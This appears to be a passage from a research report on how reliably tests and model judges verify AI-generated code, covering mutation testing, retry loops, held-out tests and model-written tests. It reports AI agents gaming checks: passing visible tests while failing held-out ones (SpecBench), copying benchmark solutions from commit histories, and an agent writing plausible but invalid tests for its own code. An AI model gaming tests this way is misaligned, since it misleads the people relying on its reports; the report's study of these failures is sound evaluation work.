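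To find false accepts, the developer does the opposite and gives the check programs that are known to be wrong. Mutation testing automates this. A tool makes many copies of a working program, each with one small change, such as `>` in place of `>=`, and runs the test suite on every copy. If at least one test fails, the suite has caught that change. The table shows four changes to the invoice program, assuming that the correct rule is to round the total:

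| Change to the program | One line of 10.00, expected tax 1.00 | Three lines of 0.33, expected tax 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Round the tax on each line | 1.00, missed | 0.09, caught |
| Always round down | 1.00, missed | 0.09, caught |
| Use a rate of 11% | 1.10, caught | 0.11, caught |
| Calculate tax if the total is `>= 0`, not `> 0` | 1.00, missed | 0.10, missed |

The last change has no effect, because the tax on a total of zero is zero either way. No test could catch it, so it shouldn't count. The mutation score is the share of the remaining changes that the suite catches:

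mutation score = changes caught / (all changes − changes with no effect)

The first test alone scores 1 out of 3, and both tests together score 3 out of 3. A real program may have thousands of changes, and somebody often has to work out which of the missed ones have no effect.

Mutation testing would have exposed the lenient registration test in SWE-bench Pro. If the tool changed the program to require an email address, both tests would still pass. But it would not have exposed the flipt test. The program and the test contained the same mistake, so a change that corrected the operator would make the test fail, and the tool would count the correction as a caught fault. The mutation score measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in the program, not whether the expected answers are right, so a person who knows the intended behaviour still has to check those answers.

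The changes also have to resemble the mistakes that will occur when the check is in use. A test suite that catches every swapped `>` may still miss an error caused by an agent misreading the requirements.

### Estimating errors from a sample

Expert review of real work avoids that problem, because the mistakes are the ones that the model actually made. Since experts can't review everything, they take a random sample. Suppose they examine 100 randomly chosen solutions that a check has accepted and find that 12 are wrong. The best estimate is that 12% of the accepted work is wrong. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a share *p* in a sample of *n*, with z = 1.96:

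(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.12 and n = 100, the interval runs from 7% to 20%. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to show that the check has a problem, but not to measure the problem precisely.

The 12% is not the check's false-accept rate, which is the share of all wrong solutions that the check accepts. To calculate that, the experts also have to look at rejected work. Suppose the model submitted 1,000 solutions and the check accepted 800, so about 96 of the accepted ones are wrong. The experts then examine a random 100 of the 200 rejected solutions and find that 70 are wrong and 30 are right. About 140 of the rejected solutions are therefore wrong, and the false-accept rate is

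96 / (96 + 140) = 41%

The check accepts about two in five wrong solutions, but only 12% of the solutions it accepts are wrong, because most of the submitted solutions were right. In the same samples, it rejected about 60 right solutions and accepted 704, a false-reject rate of 60/764, or 8%.

If a better model gets only 100 of 1,000 solutions wrong and the check's two rates stay the same, about 5% of the accepted work will be wrong. Someone tracking only that figure might think the check had improved. The figure can also rise while the check stays the same, because false accepts build up if a model can keep trying until something passes. METR found that maintainers would refuse about half of the passing patches. That is also a share of accepted work, so it depends on the models as well as the tests.

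This holds only if the experts are right. If they catch every bad solution but also misjudge 5% of good ones, then when they judge 12 of 100 accepted solutions to be wrong, only about 7 are. METR controlled for this by including human patches, whose 68% acceptance rate shows how large the correction can be.

### Repairing, renumbering and retiring

Repairing a check may invalidate its old verdicts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how Epoch dealt with two faulty problems in January 2026. In one, only the grading program was wrong, so Epoch regraded the models' old answers, and five models gained a correct answer. In the other, the problem itself was misstated, so the old answers were to the wrong question. Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on that tier. It then changed the benchmark's version number so readers can tell which scores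 are comparable.

Epoch found a third error in a public example problem. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but its author had meant to ask a different one. A loop that used this problem as its check would have pushed those models away from a correct answer.

FrontierMath could be repaired one problem at a time, but better tests wouldn't have fixed SWE-bench Verified, because its tasks and solutions are public and models have already learned some of them in training. SWE-bench Pro also leaked solutions through the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from those histories. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench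 Pro as well. It now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models, since the tests in a pull request were only meant to check one change.

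## Repeated attempts against an incomplete test suite

The models METR assessed had one attempt at each SWE-bench task, but a model in a loop can keep trying until an answer passes. The share of accepted answers that are wrong then depends mainly on how often the model is right and how often the check accepts a wrong answer.

### The most that retrying can achieve

Suppose a model gets a task right with probability *p* on each attempt, and the check passes every right answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones. An attempt then has three possible outcomes:

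- a right answer that passes, with probability p
- a wrong answer that passes, with probability (1 − p)f
- a wrong answer that fails, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f)

After a failure, the loop discards the answer and tries again under the same conditions, so failures don't change the odds between the first two outcomes. The answer that finally passes is therefore right with probability

accuracy = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

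The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. With f = 0.05, accuracy is about 97% for a model that is right 60% of the time, 83% for one that is right 20% of the time, and 29% for one that is right 2% of the time. With a limit of ten attempts, the last model produces a right answer 15% of the time, a wrong answer that passes 36%, and no passing answer 49%. With a hundred, something nearly always passes, but it is wrong 71% of the time.

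The same formula gives the largest share of wrong answers a check can pass if 95% of accepted answers are to be right: 7.9% when p = 0.6, 1.3% when p = 0.2, and 0.1% when p = 0.02. Models that need more retries therefore need stricter checks.

Real checks also reject some right answers. *Verifiers* for mathematics benchmarks, for example, often accept only some of the valid answers, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out. If the check passes a share *t* of right answers, the formula becomes

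accuracy = tp / (tp + (1 − p)f)

If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the accuracy of accepted answers depends only on p and the ratio f/t, where f is the share of wrong answers the check passes and t is the share of right answers it passes. Rejecting half of the right answers therefore lowers accuracy as much as passing twice as many wrong ones. With p = 0.2, f = 0.05 and t = 1, either change lowers accuracy from 83% to 71%. If the check never passes a wrong answer, false rejections only increase the number of attempts needed.

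When attempts are limited, false rejects also leave tasks unfinished. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of ending with a right answer after at most *N* attempts as

accuracy × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = tp + (1 − p)f

In Iyengar's data, a coding agent resolved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified issues with a single attempt at each. Filtering its patches through a model-based check lowered this to 25.1%, because the check rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

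These formulas assume that attempts at a task are independent and that *f* stays fixed. They also apply to one task at a time, so using an average success rate over many tasks can be misleading. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

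The value of *f* also varies between tasks. In the invoice example, both rounding methods pass a test with one line of 10.00. If the model's only mistake is rounding each line, *f* is 1 for that test, so the accuracy is *p* and retrying doesn't improve it.

### Experiments with short programs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises with a few tests per exercise. They used those tests as the check and judged which answers were actually correct with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same exercises. Each model made at least 200 attempts per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise. With unlimited retries, a model's accuracy would equal the share of its passing answers that also passed the extra tests.

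The weaker the model, the more of its passing answers were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear. For many weaker models, even unlimited retrying would not have matched the accuracy of GPT-4o on a single attempt. These models are old now, but the argument applies to any pair. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing answers, the weak model can't match it by retrying.

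Some of the mistakes were simple. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a model's solution also converted each number to a whole number, turning 2.5 into 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the solution passed.

Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the passing answers were right. The extra tests also have faults. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every answer that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, mostly because of a bug in the program that compares answers. Some tasks also don't specify how to handle unusual input such as an empty list, so the extra tests probably reject a few acceptable answers.

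### Why later attempts are less reliable

Accuracy also falls as a loop works through a set of tasks, because the easy tasks pass first and the hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues estimated the relevant figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. About 58% of the tasks were easy, and the model got these right 87% of the time. It got the others right 13% of the time. The tests passed all right answers and 25% of wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, these figures give:

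| Attempt | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 559 | 110 | 84% |
| Second | 85 | 61 | 58% |
| Third | 28 | 39 | 42% |
| Fourth | 16 | 25 | 38% |
| All later attempts | 29 | 48 | 37% |

From the third attempt on, the test suite accepts more wrong answers than right ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts and report the remaining tasks as unsolved. Without a limit, it would finish every task, but only 72% of the answers would be right.

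In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, even when attempts were free. When the harm from a wrong answer was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. When the harm was high enough, it was better not to use the model at all. The limit also depends on the model. For some models, the share of wrong answers rose much more slowly with each attempt, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

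The order of attempts also matters when a loop has many tasks and a fixed budget. With the figures above, one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks yields 559 right answers and 110 wrong ones. If the loop instead retries each task until an answer passes, it finishes about 540 tasks in the same number of attempts, with 387 right answers and 153 wrong ones. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that trying each task once before returning to the failures is the best policy for a large pool of tasks, provided the check's false-accept and false-reject rates add up to less than 1. This policy doesn't raise the limit on accuracy, because a loop that continues until every task has passed still ends with 72% of its answers right.

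### Stronger models against the same tests

A better model is right more often, but the same tests may catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the share of wrong answers that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs, which a short test suite leaves out.

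This is consistent with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues because they measured the share of *passing* answers that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of *wrong* answers that pass. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong one is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass. The formula gives an accuracy among passing answers of 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. The strong model's passing answers are still more reliable, but the check improves its accuracy much less.

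Iyengar's recent analysis reuses attempts that other researchers, including Stroebl and colleagues, had already published, so it has no results for the newest models on these tests. GPT-4o's figure may also be somewhat too high. GPT-4o got few answers wrong, so a handful of exercises with faulty extra tests could make a large difference. However, the same pattern appeared on MBPP and on CodeContests, a set of harder problems from programming competitions.

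An error rate measured with one model therefore may not hold for the next. The earlier example, in which a better model reduced wrong solutions to 5% of accepted work, kept the check's error rates constant. If the better model's wrong solutions passed twice as often, the figure would be 9%. Developers need to audit a new sample of accepted and rejected work whenever they change the model.

Another correction is to adjust the passing threshold, which is possible for checks that give a score but not for a pass/fail test suite. Iyengar looked at 19 reward models, which score answers, and found that for 16 of them, a larger Llama model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than a smaller one's. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold so that the same share of right answers passed for both Llama models, this was true of only 9.

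Adding more model judges doesn't always help either. On a set of mathematics problems, a majority of nine verdicts accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single verdict. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote reinforces shared mistakes like these. The majority also accepted slightly more right answers, so the final results hardly changed. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, a majority of nine verdicts accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single verdict did.

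### Search and training move towards whatever passes

The formula describes fresh, independent attempts, but most coding agents revise their earlier work. A search program can also keep several versions and prompt the model to improve the one with the best test results. Training adjusts the model itself to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely.

Methods that revise earlier attempts based on test scores can find right answers much more often than independent attempts, because a revision can fix a real error. But models sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task it was meant to test, and a change that does this can raise the score as much as one that makes the program correct. The search keeps both kinds of change. Each new version builds on versions that scored well, so a wrong version is more likely to pass than a random wrong answer. The false-accept rate therefore rises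 during the search, and a formula that uses the initial rate overestimates accuracy.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the result on 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a specification and a visible test suite, which mostly tests one feature at a time. A held-out suite combines the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. For each program they calculated

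gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had an average gap of 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method. Gaps tended to be larger for weaker models and for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size was only a rough predictor of the gap (R² = 0.21).

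Zhao and colleagues call every gap between visible and held-out test scores "reward hacking", but this label is too broad, since they found that deliberate exploits were rare. In one case, a database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because the agent had written a separate routine for each feature, and the routines couldn't share the information that a combined query needs. This was ordinary incomplete work that the visible tests couldn't detect. The gap also has to be read together with the scores, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

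In one run, search made the result worse. The agent had produced a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search method selected another program that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Evidence on longer searches is less clear. In SpecBench, the typical gap grew late in the search with two of the methods and stayed roughly flat with the third. In an earlier study, described in the paper's appendix, agents tried to speed up small GPU programs. The share of tasks where the program ran faster in isolation but did not speed up a realistic workload rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of these may have been real improvements too small to affect the whole workload. Neither study compared search with the same number of independent attempts, so they don't show how much of the gap the search itself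 caused.

### Held-out tests and fuller visible tests

Held-out tests help because the loop doesn't push the model towards passing them. When the model is right 2% of the time and a visible check passes 5% of its wrong answers, only 29% of the accepted answers are right. If held-out tests then catch 95% of the accepted wrong answers, that figure rises to 89%. To catch them, the held-out tests have to cover something the visible tests don't, because tests that repeat the same cases with different numbers would probably pass the same wrong programs.

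Held-out tests lose their advantage if the loop uses them repeatedly. Suppose a held-out suite misses 5% of wrong programs, and the loop makes a new attempt whenever a program fails. After 20 wrong programs, there is a 64% chance that at least one has passed. Developers can avoid this by using one hidden suite for feedback and another for a single final verdict. Returning only the failing inputs, as Sion and April did, reveals less than showing the tests, but the model can still learn something about the hidden suite from each input.

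Held-out tests can also reveal requirements that the visible ones miss. Zhao and colleagues ran Carlini's C compiler on their two suites, and it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs it should have rejected, a weakness The Shape of Code had reported. Nobody had developed this compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, so the gap can't result from fitting them. But half of the 299 held-out tests came from GCC's torture tests, which Carlini's agents had used during development, so 83.3% may be too high.

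Zhao and colleagues tried to improve the visible tests by adding ones that combine features, and the results varied by task. The gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 to 9 points for a database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. They suggest that the extra tests help when a model can do the work and lacks only the feedback. A smaller gap may just mean that the visible tests have become harder to pass, so the held-out score is a better measure of improvement.

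Extra tests can also cause more false rejects. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal, 2026) used two model judges to look for tests that require details missing from the task description. The judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), checks written by four current coding agents caught 65% to 82% of violations but raised false alarms in 15% to 27% of cases. Because accuracy depends on the ratio f/t, a stricter suite that halves the false accepts but also rejects half of the right answers leaves accuracy unchanged and doubles the number of attempts the loop needs.

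## Tests the model writes for its own code

The tests discussed so far came mostly from people or from an older program, but agents also write tests for their own code. Those tests were misleading in svb, another of James Ferguson's projects in the report by Li and colleagues.

svb compresses whole numbers for files from nanopore sequencing machines, which record DNA as an electrical signal. It had to use the same format as existing programs, StreamVByte. While writing it, Claude Code repeatedly replaced the required method with a simpler one that was wrong. It also wrote tests that looked plausible and passed but weren't valid. Ferguson caught the errors by reading the code at every iteration.

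He doesn't describe the tests, but compression makes this kind of mistake easy. The obvious test is a round trip, which compresses some numbers, decompresses them and compares the result with the original. Signal files often avoid negative numbers by storing 0, −1, 1 and −2 as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the agent's compressor mixes up the signs, storing 1 as 1 and −1 as 2, and its decompressor reverses the same wrong rule. Every round trip succeeds, but any other program that opens the file will read every nonzero number with the wrong sign. The released version's tests send data between svb and an established library, which exposes such errors in any format both support.

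The agent's own checks worked much better in HI.SIM, an existing C program that simulates DNA sequencing reads. Andrew Ho asked GPT-5.2 to make it faster. The agent designed its own workloads and regression checks, and its changes cut the running time by 24% on a reference workload. After a second pass with GPT-5.6, the total reduction across four workloads was 31%, and the output was still byte-for-byte identical to the original program's.

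The agent chose the inputs, but the old program supplied every expected output, so nobody had to interpret a requirement or set a tolerance. The choice of inputs still matters, because identical output is evidence only about the code those inputs run. One change was a shortcut for reads without sequencing errors, and the benchmark reads had an average length of 15,000 letters and an average error rate of 1%. If every letter had that error rate independently, the chance of an error-free read would be 0.99¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero, and the benchmark would never have run the shortcut. The agent's regression checks may have used other settings.

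Like HI.SIM, svb had a complete standard, since existing files and libraries determine exactly which bytes are right. The svb agent did well on the new decoding methods once Ferguson had specified them, and had most of its trouble with the standard ones. A more likely explanation than a missing standard is that the HI.SIM agent built its checks around the old program's output, while the svb agent built its tests around its own code. The projects also used different models, and making small changes to a working program is easier than writing a new one.

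### Recording what the code does

A model that can see the code may write down what the code does as the expected result. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), Konstantinou and colleagues had models write assertions, the lines of a test that state the expected result, and judge whether given assertions were right. The models tended to capture the program's actual behaviour rather than its intended behaviour. Test and variable names like the ones developers choose helped, presumably because they hint at the code's purpose.

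The models produced at least one valid assertion for up to 97% of the unfinished tests they received, and their tests had a higher mutation score than EvoSuite's. A high mutation score shows that tests are sensitive to changes in the code, but a sensitive test can still expect the wrong answer, as the flipt test in SWE-bench Pro did. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* summarises a follow-up study in which generating tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults the tests detected from 25% to about 14%.

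Many tools carry this risk. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 75% of the approaches that use language models to generate oracles give the model the program under test, 30% give it a specification, and 20% give it documentation.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* also reports a new experiment on 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. The researchers put small faults into the new code, such as a changed comparison or constant. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then received the old code and the faulty new code and wrote a test for the changed lines. It had up to six turns to make the test pass. The researchers ran each final test on both the faulty and the correct code:

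| Faulty code | Correct code | Effect of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| fails | passes | reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| passes | passes | misses the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| fails | fails | invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In SciPy, for example, one fault inverted a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The generated test passes only if the call raises that error, so it will fail when somebody fixes the fault and make the correct code look broken.

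Test generators normally keep only tests that pass on the code being tested. Of the tests such a tool would have kept, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforced the fault. The tool would have discarded every test that revealed a fault, because those tests fail, just as invalid ones do. A developer who investigated all the failing tests would have found a real fault in about one of every seven to nine. Some tests may have revealed the fault at first but stopped doing so when the model revised them to pass.

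The researchers then followed the tests that enforced a fault through later versions of each project. At the end of the studied history, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced it, and nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The simulation made the tests more likely to survive than they would be in practice, because the researchers put the fault back into every version and nobody reviewed or corrected a test. The detection rates of the projects' own later tests are more worrying. Those tests detected 36% of these faults in SciPy but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas, so developers would often have had no other test to contradict the wrong one.

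Models can sometimes work out the intended behaviour from faulty code. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* tested StarCoder and GPT-4o mini on 36 real Java bugs, giving them an input that triggers each bug without telling them there was one. When they were also given the whole faulty class (the unit of code containing the bug), 54% of their attempts produced assertions that failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. With only the test input, 41% did.

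The extra information can come from a comment, as one of these bugs shows. A comment in the Java library jsoup describes a "deep copy" of a list of safe web-page elements, which means later changes to the original shouldn't affect the copy, but the code below it lets the two share data. The comment acts as a small specification, so a model that follows it can write the right test even though the code is wrong. The 54% can't be compared directly with the 2% to 5% in the table, because these models received an input that triggers the bug and didn't have to revise their tests until the tests passed.

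### Tests written from a description

If the model writes the tests before any code exists, it can't copy the code's mistakes, but it has to work out each expected result itself and often gets it wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35% to 51% of the tests written by Gemma, a small Google model, were valid on one set of programming tasks. On another set, 54% to 73% of the tests written by a much larger coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family were valid.

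Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, examined the expected outputs separately. They used 114 programming-competition tasks, each with three programs that the judges had accepted, and considered only inputs for which all three gave the same output. On those inputs, the expected outputs written by two small Qwen models matched the accepted programs' outputs 28% and 50% of the time. A model could return up to three tests at once, and the whole set was right in only 3% and 5% of cases.

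Verifiers in the experiment by Sion and April did far better, with genuinely wrong expectations in at most 2.3% of their tests. They were newer models working from precise requirements for a simple service. To predict the output of a competition program, a model may have to do a long calculation without running code. Its errors there come more from a lack of skill than from a lack of information, so they should become rarer as models improve.

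A trusted program can do the calculation instead, but its output doesn't show whether the input is allowed. Suppose a task guarantees a list of at least one number, and a generated test supplies an empty list. The trusted program may print 0 and another may print nothing. Neither is wrong, but the second program fails if the test requires 0. When Liang and colleagues used one accepted program as the reference, altering the inputs appeared to increase the share of faulty programs detected by about 12 percentage points. After they removed the tests on which the other accepted programs disagreed or crashed, the gain was about 2 points. Two doctoral students examined a sample of the removed inputs, and both judged about 94% of them invalid and 4% valid.

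Liang and colleagues also tried a loop in which the model was told which faulty programs its earlier tests had caught. For comparison, they gave it feedback with the results shuffled. On the 114 tasks, the real feedback changed the share of faulty programs caught by +0.1 points for one model and −0.5 for the other. On another set of tasks, the changes were +2.0 and +0.3 points, so a small benefit is possible, but more rounds did not make these tests reliable.

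### How much an independent test adds

Suppose a requirement has one right reading and one wrong one, and that the code and the test each follow the wrong one 20% of the time. The code passes whenever both follow the same reading. If the errors are independent, the possible outcomes are:

| | Test follows the right reading | Test follows the wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Code follows the right reading | 64%, passes | 16%, fails |
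| Code follows the wrong reading | 16%, fails | 4%, passes |

The code passes on 68% of tasks, including 4% where it is wrong, so 5.9% of the passing code is wrong. If the code and the test always follow the same reading of the task, all the code passes and 20% of it is wrong, so the test adds nothing. If the test copies the code's reading on half of the tasks and is independent on the rest, 14.3% of the passing code is wrong.

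Even with independent errors, the test is at fault in half of the failures. A loop that changes the code until it passes always ends up with the interpretation in the test, so 20% of the finished code is wrong, the same share as with no test. If somebody who knows the right interpretation settles each disagreement, only the 4% on which both code and test were wrong remains. An independent test is therefore most useful for finding the tasks that need someone outside the loop to settle the interpretation.

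The result also depends on how many ways there are to be wrong. With four equally likely wrong readings, independent errors coincide on only 1% of tasks, and 1.5% of the passing code is wrong. A second attempt usually exposes a random slip because slips can take many forms, but a single tempting misreading is much harder to expose this way.

Ghanem proposes a ratio to measure how far errors are shared. It is the fraction of the builder's own errors that the check misses, divided by the fraction it misses when someone else plants the errors. In the example, the ratio is 1 if the code and test are independent, 3 if the test copies the code's interpretation of the task half of the time, and 5 if they always agree.

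### Separately written programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a majority vote decides the output. Engineers hoped that the programs would fail independently, and John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe that experiment and repeat it with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

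Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program from the same specification without communicating. The program decides whether to launch an interceptor missile based on the positions of radar points. Every version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

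Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to five coding agents, using 23 models in total, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 tests, and 27 of those then made no errors on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their errors were independent.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. A program that uses the larger circle would wrongly report that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2. The two circles are the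 same whenever all the triangle's angles are below 90 degrees, which means many tests can't expose the mistake.

Changing the agent didn't remove this overlap. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of same-agent pairs and 55% of different-agent pairs. Programs in different languages also often failed together.

Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. However, a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for 218 of the 387, and any two better programs can outvote it. Voting helped much less with the common mistake. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed on several hundred inputs each, apparently mostly because of the circle. About 31% of the groups include at least two of those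 18, and almost the same share of groups had failures.

### A fresh context or a different model

These results suggest that a second attempt helps most with unusual errors. Starting the tester in a separate context, without the builder's conversation or code, removes one reason for the two to make the same errors. In their main comparison, Sion and April planted 46 faults in their three services. A verifier in a fresh context detected significantly more of them than the builder's own tests did.

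The builder's programs were correct, so it hadn't misread the requirements, but its tests left out some interactions between features. Verifiers with a fresh context took a second, wider look at the same specification, but they had no new facts. A fresh context can at most show that a fact is missing. For example, the verifiers flagged the handling of capital letters outside the basic English alphabet as an open question, which somebody still had to decide.

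A verifier from another company did not detect more of the planted faults. This is weak evidence against using a different model, because the main reason to use one is to catch the builder's own misreadings, and there were none here. Planted faults provide only the denominator of Ghanem's ratio.

The people who moved MHCflurry to PyTorch had a better experience with two models. They say in the report by Li and colleagues that Claude Code and Codex caught different errors when they reviewed each other's work, and that switching between them helped when one was stuck. But some reviews led the agents to add unnecessary code, which introduced more bugs. A second model can add information if it has learned a fact that the first one hasn't, but both may miss an unstated rounding rule or a common mistake in geometry.

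### Agreement among many programs and tests

CodeT uses agreement to choose between programs when none of the programs or tests is known to be right. The model writes many candidate programs and many tests, and the method runs every program on every test. It then groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. In the version by Taherkhani and colleagues, each group gets the score

score = tests passed × √(programs in the group)

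The method picks a program from the group with the highest score. The square root keeps a large group of mediocre programs from getting the top score too easily. Taherkhani and colleagues then discard every test that the chosen program fails.

Suppose the right rule in the invoice example is to round the tax on the total. A model writes ten programs, of which seven round the tax on each line and three round it on the total. It also writes ten tests. Six use a single-line invoice, so all ten programs pass them. Three give 0.09 as the correct tax on three lines of 0.33, and one gives 0.10. The seven wrong programs pass nine tests and score 9 × √7 = 23.8, while the three right ones pass seven tests and score 7 × √3 = 12.1. The method therefore chooses a wrong program and discards the only test that could reveal the error.

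If the right reading had been the more common one, the same method would have removed the wrong programs and tests. Voting favors whichever answer is more common, but adds no information about which one is right. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in 20% of independent attempts. The mistake will appear in a majority of three attempts 10% of the time, and in a majority of nine 2% of the time. If the model makes the mistake in 60% of attempts, the figures are 65% and 73%.

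Taherkhani and colleagues combined this method with voting on the expected result of each test and having the model question and revise its own programs. The combination raised the share of valid tests by up to 39% over simpler methods. That gain is plausible because invented function names and arithmetic errors vary from one attempt to the next. When the programs split into two large groups, showing a person an input on which the groups disagree may be more useful than choosing the larger group.

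### People who review only the tests

A person who knows the rounding rule can add the missing information by checking one expected value, without reading any code. Sion and April propose a document for this purpose, called the Verification Contract. It lists what a verifier separate from the builder must demonstrate about the program before release, and a person approves it before the code is written. In their example, the rule is that users can read only their own documents, and the verifier must show that nobody can reach another user's document directly, through a list or search, or by exporting files. The contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the amount of code. Sion and April didn't test the contract, and the verifiers in their experiment worked directly from the specification.

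The errors a reviewer can catch depend on what the test shows. Someone who knows SciPy would probably notice a test that requires an ordinary default call to fail. An accountant could spot an expected tax of 0.09. But in the example of the mixed-up signs, a reviewer would see only a reasonable requirement that the numbers match before and after compression. To see the problem, the reviewer would have to notice that the test never uses another program to open the file. With svb, Ferguson had to read the code to find errors that plausible tests had missed.

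The order of work also matters because, as Ghanem points out, people who see a machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. A reviewer shown a test with 0.09 already filled in may just confirm that three times 0.03 is 0.09, while one who gets the invoice without the answer has to decide how to round. The students who examined inputs for Liang and colleagues saw the task, its public examples and the input. For each input they considered valid, they worked out the expected output without seeing what any program had printed.

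## Models that judge their own answers

A generated test runs the program, so part of the verdict comes from what the program does. In many loops, the model instead reads an answer, often its own, and states whether it is right, without running anything. This method can also be used on material that no test can execute, such as a holiday plan or a proof in ordinary language. The quality of these verdicts is easiest to measure on puzzles, because a short program can check whether each answer is right.

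### GPT-4 on puzzles and plans

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4, a leading model at the time, on 100 problems from each of four tasks:

- Game of 24: combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring: colour the points of a network with a fixed number of colours so that no two connected points match.
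- Blocksworld: list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another.
- Mystery Blocksworld: solve the same kind of problem with the moves renamed to unrelated words, such as "succumb".

GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged and criticised it in response to a separate request. If GPT-4 accepted the answer, the loop stopped. Otherwise the answer and the criticism went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, an ordinary program that is always right replaced GPT-4 as the judge and pointed out the first error. A third version gave no feedback and repeated the original question up to 15 times until the program accepted an answer.

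| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judges | Program judges and explains | Program judges, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

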